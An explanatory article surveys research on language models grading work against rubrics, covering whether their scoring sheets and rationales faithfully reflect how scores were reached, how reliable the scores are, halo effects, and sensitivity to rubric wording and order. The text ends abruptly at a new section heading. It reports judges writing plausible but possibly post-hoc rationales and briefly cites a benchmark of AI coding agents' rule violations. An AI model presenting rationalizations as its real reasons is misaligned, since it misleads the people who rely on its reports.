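# Rubric-Based Scoring by Language Models and the Faithfulness of Their Shown Work

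## What does a model's scoring sheet claim, and when is the claim faithful?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade work as well as produce it. Researchers call a model in this role a *judge*. The judge receives a piece of work, usually a text, with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score or a verdict. It often also returns marks on separate criteria, a calculation, and a few sentences of reasons. This extra material looks like a record of how the judge arrived at the score. Whether it is one matters to a student who wants to contest a grade and to an engineer who wants to know why a judge grades badly.

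The instructions often include a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, sometimes with described score levels and weights. The idea comes from schools. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics for language models by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgment, an analytic rubric for a score on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric for yes-or-no answers to many small questions. The survey's definition of a rubric also requires the criteria to be independent of one another and separately checkable. These requirements apply to the rubric itself, not to how the judge uses it, so even when a rubric lists accuracy and clarity separately, the judge can let its view of one affect its score for the other.

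Judges commonly either give a single answer a numerical score or compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) includes a typical comparison prompt, which gives the judge a document and two summaries of it and asks which summary is better overall, with an explanation of two to four sentences. A variant names four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness, fluency). The paper describes this variant as a weighted sum of criterion scores, but the printed prompt asks only for a verdict and an explanation, so readers have no scores to check the sum against.

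Benchmarks use such scores to rank models. Chen and colleagues classify MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, as holistic and HealthBench, a medical test, as atomic. Developers also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens behavior that scores well. They do this especially for tasks where no program can check the answer. Schools use models to grade essays and short answers, and employers use them to rank applicants.

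### One scoring sheet

Suppose a judge grades a history essay out of 10 and returns this:

| Criterion | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Clarity | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Completeness | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | | | **7.6** |

A paragraph of reasons follows, stating that the dates are right apart from one error, two long sections are hard to follow, and the essay covers nearly everything the question asked for.

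The 8, 6 and 9 are *criterion scores*, the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are *stated weights*, and the paragraph is a *rationale*, which a judge may write before or after the score. The *total* is the sum of each criterion score times its weight. If the judge had looked at the essay and answered "7.6" directly, that would be an *overall judgment*. The two are easy to confuse because a judge can write an overall judgment in the box marked "total".

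Anyone who takes the sheet at face value believes four things, and each can be false while the other three are true:

- Each criterion score follows from the essay and from that criterion's wording. Perhaps the rubric defines completeness as covering five named causes of a war, and the judge gave a 9 because the essay was long. The rationale might even admit as much.
- The total follows from the criterion scores. A judge could score the three criteria properly, then write down a total from general impression that happens to land on 7.6. The arithmetic would look perfect.
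- The weights are those stated. Suppose someone collects the same judge's overall judgments on several hundred essays and estimates how much they vary with each criterion. These *implied weights* might come out at 0.2 for accuracy and 0.6 for clarity. The sum on the sheet would still be a correct sum, but the 0.5 beside accuracy would misdescribe what the judge prizes when it isn't doing sums.
- The reasons name what moved the score. The rationale blames two long sections for the 6 in clarity, but undefined jargon may have cost the marks. Since the rubric counts both under clarity, the 6 is legitimate, and the student rewrites the wrong pages.

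A *cue* is information that should not affect the score, such as a label naming the author or the order in which two answers appear. A cue can still affect the score through any of these gaps, and the finished sheet may look the same whether or not it did.

### Faithful, plausible, accurate, consistent

Shown work is *faithful* when it describes what actually determined the score, and *plausible* when it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The usual reference for this distinction is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They argue that people who rate explanations by reading them can judge only plausibility, not faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation.

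Usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the grounds for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, but the highlights would give no true information about how the model worked. A rationale that students find helpful could be just as uninformative about how the model scored their work.

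Language models also produce plausible rationales easily. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this to training on huge amounts of human writing, which rewards answers that sound like a person's. So a well-written rationale is weak evidence of how the model reached the score. It may be a *post-hoc rationalization*, meaning reasons written to fit a score the model had already settled on other grounds.

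Accuracy and consistency are also distinct from these. A score is *accurate* when it matches what the work deserves, which in practice means the score competent experts would give. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that separates faithfulness from giving a correct argument for the answer, since a model can reach the right answer one way and present a different, sound argument for it. Outputs are *consistent* when the total agrees with the criterion scores, the reasons agree with the marks, and repeated runs agree with each other. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) discusses a review by Parcalabescu and Frank, who claim that many published tests of faithfulness actually measure this kind of self-consistency.

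A score can be accurate, and its scoring sheet consistent and plausible, even when the shown work is unfaithful. Suppose experts would also give the essay 7.6, but the judge settled on a bit over seven and a half because the prose was confident, then chose three criterion scores that produce that result and wrote reasons to match. This matters because the judge may well also give 7.6 to an equally polished essay with half its facts wrong.

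Now suppose the essay has several dates wrong, and the judge learned the same wrong dates in training. It checks each date, finds only one error, and gives 8 for accuracy where a historian would give 4. The total should have been 2.0 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 5.6. The judge's total is two points too high, but the sheet is entirely faithful, because the accuracy score came from checking dates and the total came from the sum. It is also the easier of the two sheets to repair, since a historian can find the error, change one cell and get the right total. An explanation method has to cover a model's mistakes as well, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness not to depend on correct answers.

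They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. It is more reasonable to ask that a scoring sheet be faithful enough for some purpose. For instance, if the accuracy score rose from 8 to 10, the total ought to rise by 1.0. Even faithfulness in this weaker sense is hard to measure, because nobody observes the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers use proxies for it that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

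### Are human scoring sheets any better?

People fill in scoring sheets too, and researchers have long studied whether people know why they judge as they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position had affected their choice, virtually all of them said it had not.

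In another of their experiments, one closer to grading, students watched an interview with a college teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most of those who saw the cold version found all three irritating. This is the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the scores for separate criteria. But the students reversed cause and effect, saying that his looks, manner and accent had lowered their overall liking of him. The equivalent on a scoring sheet would be criterion scores that are derived from an overall judgment but presented as its basis.

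Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons consult a theory of what normally causes such a judgment. They cite an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a job applicant's file. The experimenters varied five details, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers' reports of what had influenced them correlated .94 with the true effects when they judged her intelligence, but only between −.31 and .14 when they judged how likable, sympathetic or flexible she was. Other people, who never saw the file and guessed how such details would matter, did just as well (.98 on intelligence). So people can report their reasons correctly without any inside knowledge of them. Similarly, a model that writes "the factual slip lowered the score" may be right only because factual slips usually lower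 scores.

The 1977 results are open to question because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and because, as they conceded, some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that the stocking case concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. This distinction may defend introspection, but it doesn't help a student much, because the student wants to know what affected the grade.

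People can apparently report their own weights fairly well when the attributes are laid out in front of them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between these reports and weights fitted to their actual choices, averaged across participants, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. Around half the people in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also seem to have done more than guess from a shared theory of how people choose, because observers who saw all the same choices and earned bonuses for accuracy did clearly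 worse. The study did not test influences missing from the list of attributes, such as position on a table.

The best evidence here on grading itself comes from a small study, *Mark my words* (Bloxham, Boyd and Orr, 2011), in which 12 university lecturers thought aloud while each graded two assignments. The study found no sign of anyone giving marks to separate elements and then combining them. Lecturers mostly placed the work as a whole in a grade band, as when one said, "it's a C but it's a high C so I'll give it 58". Four of the 12 had no written criteria to hand, and those who consulted criteria tended to do so afterwards, to refine, check or justify the mark. Bloxham and colleagues think that using criteria afterwards may be the only workable way to apply them to complex work, and do not see it as cynical. But a scoring sheet that presented such a mark as a weighted sum would be unfaithful.

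Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) reach a similar-sounding conclusion on much weaker grounds in a larger study, *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*. They audited 400 grading traces, in which 10 expert tutors marked 100 school essays on ten criteria and highlighted passages as evidence for each mark. From these traces they built a reconstructed score, meant to capture how much of the tutor's grade the cited evidence supports. They report that removing criteria changes this score substantially while removing cited passages hardly changes it, and suggest that the passages may be mainly post-hoc justification.

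The result about passages follows from the formula. For each criterion, the reconstruction computes

support = (1/n) × (m/M + m/M + … + m/M), with one term for each of the n cited passages,

where m is the tutor's mark on the criterion and M the maximum. The mark belongs to the criterion, so every passage contributes the same number. With a mark of 3 out of 4 and four passages, the support is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75)/4 = 0.75. Delete three of the passages and it is 0.75/1, which is again 0.75. Only deleting the last one changes anything, because the formula then returns zero by definition. Tutors whose marks hung on every passage they cited would produce the same "finding". Nor does the paper give any figure for the removal of passages.

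The effect of removing criteria also follows partly from the method. The reconstruction derives each criterion's weight largely from how much its support varies between essays, so removing a heavily weighted criterion tends to lower the score a lot. The paper's validation finds a highly significant difference between three criteria whose removal cuts the score by about 25% on average and three whose removal cuts it by less than 1%, but the researchers had sorted the criteria into these groups by the results of an earlier removal test. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 1.00 for values that can only lie between 0 and 1, which is impossible. The figure looks like the range from an earlier table.

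The number of passages cited per criterion explained only 16% of the variation in total scores, so it is a poor predictor of a grade. One tutor cited four passages on characters in an essay that earned a third of the marks for characters. The passages may still have mattered a great deal, since a tutor may highlight four of them because four things went wrong. Talsania and colleagues write that their analysis does not identify what caused the grades. Identifying the cause would require altering the passages and having the tutors grade the essays again, but tutors remember essays. A model can grade the altered essay with no memory of the original.

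## How reliable are the scores?

A model that grades the same essay twice, with no memory of the first grading, may give two different scores. Repeatability is one of four things people mean when they call a model judge reliable. They may also mean that its scores match those of human graders, match those of other model judges, or stay the same when the model is updated. A judge can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

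### Agreement with people

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same mark. It flatters the judge when one mark is much more common than the rest. Suppose a teacher and a judge each pass 90 of 100 essays and fail 10. They both pass the same 84 and both fail the same 4, so they agree on 88%. But two graders who handed out 90 passes and 10 fails at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% on average. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

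κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, or a correlation, which measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together.

Kappa can also be misleading when one label is rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges looked for rule violations by AI coding agents. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation and about zero on two others. Those two were so rare that nearly every label was "no violation", and a few disagreements brought kappa down to about zero even though raw agreement was high.

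Raw agreement and kappa can also differ because researchers count different comparisons for each. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 85% and kappa was about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of roughly one third, since there are three possible verdicts, but kappa would then be (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.78. A more likely cause is that their raw figure leaves out every comparison the human called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

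Good judges on suitable tasks do about as well as people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which had judges score the accuracy of answers, reports kappas of 0.781 to 0.816 for the judges that passed its test of human-likeness, compared with a human average of 0.801. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median of 0.78 between judges and medical experts across ten studies.

### Repeatability

Measuring repeatability is easy because it needs no human graders. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, a judge scored three models' answers to 9,045 questions five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time, depending on which model had written them.

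*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a worse case. Its judge scored eight successive attempts at each of 39 tables in three separate rounds. An attempt's three scores were identical 68.6% of the time, but they differed by as much as 25 points. The scores are meant to help a system pick its best attempt, but the same attempt or attempts scored highest in all three rounds for only 16 of the 39 tables.

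Much of this variation comes from *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Lowering it makes a judge's scores more repeatable but doesn't make them correct. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B, a small, older model, give 300 answers scores out of 100, three times each. It gave 97.3% of the answers the same score every time, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average of nine human graders and were 23 points too high on average. Norman and colleagues tested another small judge, Qwen 3 8B, and found a repeatability of 0.992 out of 1. They also showed it every pair of answers in both orders, so the answer in a given position should have won 50% of the time, but the actual share was 19 percentage points off.

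### Twelve judges on the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports the most thorough of these tests on essays. Twelve judges from four providers graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria. Eleven also graded 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters had scored every essay; the twelfth judge's provider withdrew access partway through. Every judge graded every essay at least three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and reported the predictions that failed.

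The judges differed most in how harshly they marked. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1000, the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219. Yet all twelve had similar correlations with the human scores, between .47 and .56. Taking 150 points off every essay would not change a judge's correlation. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who graded them, so the 189-point gap from the human scores is less certain than the 219-point spread between judges. On ASAP, the trained human raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages differed by 15 to 33%. Some of that difference is expected because there were eleven judges and only two raters, but the judges' spread was still 8 to 15 times the raters' when measured by standard deviation, which allows for the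 difference in numbers.

Harsh scoring matters wherever there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on ENEM, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, a harsh judge. Correcting Nova Lite's average with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed despite failing on the human score.

Sunkavalli also split the variation in ENEM totals by source. Differences between essays accounted for 56.7%, differences in severity between judges for 16.7%, disagreements between judges about particular essays for 14.3%, and reruns of the same judge on the same essay for 7.8%. Averaging a judge's repeated scores reduces only the last of these. Nine of the judges needed only one run to be repeatable enough by the study's standard, and the other three needed two. But the best judge's agreement with a trained rater exceeded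 the agreement between the two trained raters on only one of the four sets of ASAP essays.

### New versions of a judge

In the same audit, severity changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the ENEM essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see a large drop in results even if the students wrote equally well. Agreement with humans also changed in four of the five comparisons. Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay flat, which would have made the changes in severity hard to notice.

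Those judges ran on a hosted service, so changes in the service's software could have contributed. Zhang and Yang (2026) ruled this out in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by using fixed copies of three pairs of open models to score machine-learning research proposals. They were testing the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and Gemma 4 was perhaps stricter than Gemma 3. Upgrades don't reliably improve accuracy either. Zhang and Yang compared eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), and the only robust gain they point to came from replacing a very small Qwen3 model with a slightly larger one.

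The third pair matters most to anyone who reads rationales. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score but wrote a rationale specific to each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. The model could evidently tell the proposals apart, but its scores barely reflected the difference. Nobody could have noticed this from a single scoring sheet, because specific criticisms next to a middling score look normal. The problem depended partly on the wording of the prompt, and it didn't appear when the same model reviewed code.

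### Measuring the halo effect

Criterion scores can be repeatable without being separate judgments. On ENEM, the average correlations between a judge's scores on different criteria ran from .48 to .79 across the twelve judges. High correlations can reflect a halo effect, but a grader with no halo would also produce them, because good writers tend to be good at several things at once. Sunkavalli therefore computed *residual halo*, which removes what the general quality of the essay explains.

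The calculation starts with a statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, fitted to everyone's scores together. Leaving out a small term for repeated runs, it is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − step k

where P_k is the probability that the judge awards level k on the criterion, and "step k" is how hard it is to get from level k − 1 to level k. The fitted model gives an expected score for each essay, judge and criterion. Subtracting the expected score from the actual one leaves a residual, which the method divides by the amount of variation the model expects. The residual halo of a judge is then the correlation between its residuals on two criteria, averaged over all ten pairs of the five criteria.

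Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give each of two essays 120 for grammar and 120 for argument, but the judge gives the first essay 160 for both and the second 80 for both. If this keeps happening, the residuals correlate. A general impression of each essay is a natural explanation, but not the only one. The model uses one quality estimate per essay for all graders, so a judge that assessed each criterion separately and found more merit on each one than the other graders did would leave the same pattern.

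The results depend heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison | Judges' residual halo | Trained raters' residual halo |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on ENEM, people on ASAP | mean .264, range .15 to .49 | .00 to .07 on set 7, .26 on set 8 |
| Both on ASAP set 7 | median .19, range .07 to .36 | .36 and .47 |
| Both on ASAP set 8 | median .37, range .27 to .58 | .53 and .59 |

In the planned test, shown in the first row, the judges had much more halo than one group of human raters and about as much as the other, narrowly passing the threshold for having more halo than people. But that test compared scores on different essays, in different languages, with different criteria. Sunkavalli later had the judges score the ASAP essays on the same traits as the raters, and no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone rater on either set. This later check replaces the planned test as the better estimate,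 and it gives no credible evidence that judges have more halo than trained people.

The results don't show that the judges have less halo than the human raters, either. The same human raters' halo estimates rose from .00–.26 when the model was fitted to their scores alone to .36–.59 when it was fitted to their scores and the judges' together. This is probably because the eleven judges had more influence than the two people on the quality estimates, so the model treated a person's disagreement with the judges about an essay as a whole as halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

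There is better evidence that some of the judges' halo comes from scoring all the criteria in a single request. When six cheaper judges rescored 125 essays with a separate request for each criterion, their median residual halo fell from .31 to .16.

### Exams with an answer key

Essays have no official answer, which may be a large part of why judges disagree about them. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and gave the judges the examiners' official answers and scoring criteria where these existed. Six judges, two models at three levels of reasoning effort, graded eight sets of answers three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained 0.2%. Six other judges, which were more expensive, gave nearly the same scores. Regrading produced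 an identical score 73% of the time.

Lin then withheld some of the material from the judges on twelve of the questions and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges. The ICC was .880 when the judges had everything and .888 when they had the official answer but no criteria. Without the official answer, it fell to .628, and scores rose by 7% of full marks. Mathematics was an exception, presumably because the judges could work out the answer themselves. Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, which explains the paper's title, but on these questions the written criteria added almost nothing once the judges had the official answer.

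The 0.2% and the 16.7% from the essay audit are not directly comparable, so they don't show that answer keys make judges 80 times more alike. Lin used judges from two model families and Sunkavalli from several more. More importantly, a share of variation depends on how much the answers themselves vary. On Lin's six questions without a published rubric, the judges gave every answer nearly the same mark. Lin notes in a footnote that "a judge that gives everything 0.85 is very stable," but with so little difference between answers, the ICC was only .466, even though the judges differed from one another by about as much as on the more complex rubrics.

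*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives a clearer demonstration with KR-20, another borrowed coefficient, which measures whether the items on a checklist tend to rank answers the same way. Zhu built short science answers for which the correct verdict on every item was known. KR-20 was .5223 for a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong and .5231 for perfect scoring. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68 depending only on how widely the answers varied in quality. A coefficient like this therefore depends on the set of answers at least as much as on the judge.

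Lin had no human graders and checked accuracy with blank sheets, which always scored zero, and official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. The study therefore shows that cheap judges can apply an answer key consistently, but it gives little evidence of whether a human examiner would agree with them on a half-right answer.

### Judges that are wrong together

When several judges agree, it is tempting to take this as a sign that they are right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that with nine judges from seven model families. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of .391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

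9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong.

Even judges with very different designs make some of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models, which reason before they answer and explain their verdicts, with two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five scored the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from benchmarks with human labels. The language models cost at least 16 times as much, but they were significantly more accurate than Jev in only 4 of 27 comparisons and than the Decider in only 5.

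On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these sets and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. In 96.0% of those verdicts, the models gave the same wrong answer as Jev, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors are debatable. Of Jev's 72 errors on items rated by several people, the raters had disagreed on 62. Human raters may also have followed conventions that weren't written down for the judges. Shared training data could also contribute to the agreement among the judges.

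A decision model gives much the same scores as language models, including many of the same mistakes, without writing anything. This agreement is therefore no sign that the language models' written explanations affected their scores. Their reasoning could still have determined the scores, since two different methods can lead to the same mistakes.

### From reliable to faithful

A judge could pass every reliability test described above even if none of its rationales were faithful. For example, it could score essays by word count and then write a paragraph about accuracy and clarity. It would give the same essay the same score every time, two copies of it would always agree, and an update that improved the paragraphs would not change the scores. It might even agree fairly well with teachers, because longer essays are often better. In Lin's exams, longer answers to the same question did tend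 to score higher, apparently because they covered more of what the question asked for.

An unreliable judge can still be faithful. If it gives an essay 7 on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, it may have checked every criterion both times but missed an error on Tuesday. Each score sheet would then accurately describe how the judge reached that score.

Unreliability makes faithfulness harder to test, because nearly every test involves changing something and checking whether the score moves. In the table-recognition study, about a fifth of the scores differed between any two runs on identical inputs. A researcher who removed an author's name and saw a fifth of that judge's scores change would have no evidence that the name mattered. Noise also hides real effects. Scores from Lin's judges had a standard deviation of 0.05 of full marks between runs, so the difference between two single gradings has a standard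 deviation of about √2 × 0.05 = 0.07. A cue that shifted the score by 0.03 would not show up on one answer, though it could over many.

Scores can vary even when the input is unchanged, so measuring the effect of a change requires rerunning the unchanged input and counting only the differences that exceed that variation. When Zhang and Yang replaced the older Mistral model with the newer one, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, but only 14 of those 59 percentage points exceeded the average change from rerunning an unchanged version.

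A perfectly repeatable judge may still change its score after an edit that has no bearing on quality, so the effect of a relevant edit should be compared with that of an irrelevant one. Zhang and Yang also tried to narrow the gap between old and new versions by giving both the same facts about each proposal. As a control, they gave both irrelevant facts in the same format, which narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, slightly more than the relevant facts did.

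## Do the rubric's words decide the score on each criterion?

A student who gets a 9 for completeness will assume that the judge chose the score by applying the rubric's definition of completeness to the essay. Researchers can test this by changing the rubric and leaving the essay alone. If the definition decides the score, listing the levels from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 shouldn't affect it, but redefining "completeness" should affect it a great deal. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for judges, applies the same logic to the work being graded. Reformatting or paraphrasing an answer should leave its score unchanged, while rewriting it to break the rubric should flip the verdict.

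Most of the experiments below change only irrelevant features of the rubric. They can show that something besides a criterion's definition affects the score, but not how much the definition contributes.

### Turning the scale upside down

By convention, 5 means excellent on most rating scales. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, but kept the criteria and level descriptions the same. To compare the two versions, they subtracted each reversed score from 6. A judge that gives a summary 4 on the normal scale should give it 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4. If the judge gives it 4 again, the converted score is 2, two levels lower than the original.

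To allow for ordinary variation between runs, Kim and colleagues ran the normal rubric twice and calculated

excess disagreement = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal run and the converted reversed run

These are the results for four of the seven judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings:

| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed agree | Excess disagreement |
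|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| gpt-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| gpt-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |

Most of Gemma-4-31B's mismatches come from the reversal, because its scores almost never change when the same run is repeated. With gpt-5.4, scores change nearly as often on a repeated run as they do after the reversal. The two models would look equally robust without the repeated run.

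Excess disagreement was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and zero in the other. It exceeded 2 percentage points in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the confidence interval also lay entirely above zero. Kim and colleagues treat the 2-point threshold as a mark of practical importance, not a statistical test. The judges were prompted to write out their reasoning before scoring, so reasoning first doesn't prevent the problem.

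The level descriptions therefore largely, but not entirely, determine the score. A judge that ignored the new descriptions and gave its usual scores would have matched its normal scores only where it gave a 3, because 3 is the only score that stays the same when subtracted from 6. Even gpt-4o-mini, the worst of the seven on SummEval, matched 65% of the time.

On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest excess disagreement on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency, which is whether the summary's claims follow from the source article. On BiGGen-Bench, which has a separate rubric for each task, *theory of mind* (reasoning about what other people think and know) was among the three most affected abilities for six judges. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a text against something outside it. They offer this only as a hypothesis,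 since safety was the second most affected ability on BiGGen-Bench despite fairly explicit criteria.

They also tried averaging each normal score with the converted reversed score. Compared with a single normal run, this brought the scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. On the benchmarks that record only which of two answers is better, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases. But averaging two runs often helps even when both use the same scale direction. In a fairer comparison, across 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, averaging one run in each direction never clearly beat both alternatives, which were averaging two normal runs and averaging two reversed runs. Averaging also doesn't make a judge follow the rubric. If a judge rates a summary 4 in one direction and 2 in the other, the average is 3, a score it didn't give in either run.

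### The order and names of the levels

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made a smaller change by listing the levels from 5 down to 1 while keeping every number with its own description. This changed 20 to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the benchmark, and 32 to 46% of the scores from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing the numbers with the letters E to A changed 18 to 20% of GPT-4o's scores. Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores on MT-Bench and about 30% on the other three benchmarks.

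Some of this is noise, but how much is unknown because the study did not rerun the unchanged prompt. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but so did Kim and colleagues, and their judges still changed 2 to 36% of their scores when rerun. The changes also made little difference to accuracy. Putting the levels in descending order moved the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores on BiGGen Bench from .57 to .58.

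Adding a reference answer marked as worth 5 had a larger effect, changing about 46% of GPT-4o's scores. The reference shows the judge what a 5 looks like, and agreement with human scores improved. When the reference had a mark from 1 to 4, however, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give similar marks to the answers they graded. The researchers had a model write a new reference answer for each mark, so the text of the weak answers may have influenced the scores just as much as the mark itself.

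In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a level's position in the rubric. They listed the levels of a five-level rubric in ten orders, arranged so that each level appeared exactly twice in each position. A judge that went only by the descriptions would therefore choose each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position (27.8%) over the last (16.8%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. So position decided at least 11% of Gemma's choices, and possibly more, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in these totals.

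Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Giving them two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the average preference by about a third. Averaging over the ten orderings cancels the preference by design. It also improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with ten runs in the usual order. Ten random orderings did about as well, and three orderings gave 70% of the gain.

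Small shifts matter most when someone uses the scores to pick a winner. With four candidate answers per prompt, replacing the score from the usual order with the average score over ten orderings changed the top candidate on 15 to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since two candidates can easily get the same whole-number score from 1 to 5, and averaging usually separates them.

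### The same instruction in other words

The effect of rewording a rubric is harder to interpret, because two phrasings rarely mean exactly the same thing. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase judging prompts four times each, then gave the original and its paraphrases to five judges. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.89 when judges reran an identical prompt. Across the paraphrases it averaged 0.40 in the breakdown by task, though the paper elsewhere gives 0.24. For ten hired annotators who worked from the same paraphrases, agreement was between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the statistic.

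One prompt asks whether a response is understandable, and its stricter paraphrase asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A judge that read both closely could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second. But the annotators could have noticed such differences too, and they still agreed with one another much more than the judges did with themselves.

The effect of rewording depended heavily on the criterion. Agreement averaged 0.69 on whether an answer stuck to the evidence supplied with it, and 0.26 on the overall quality of a dialogue. This fits the hypothesis from the scale-reversal study that a criterion's exact wording matters less when the judge has a source to check against.

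### Criteria that share a prompt

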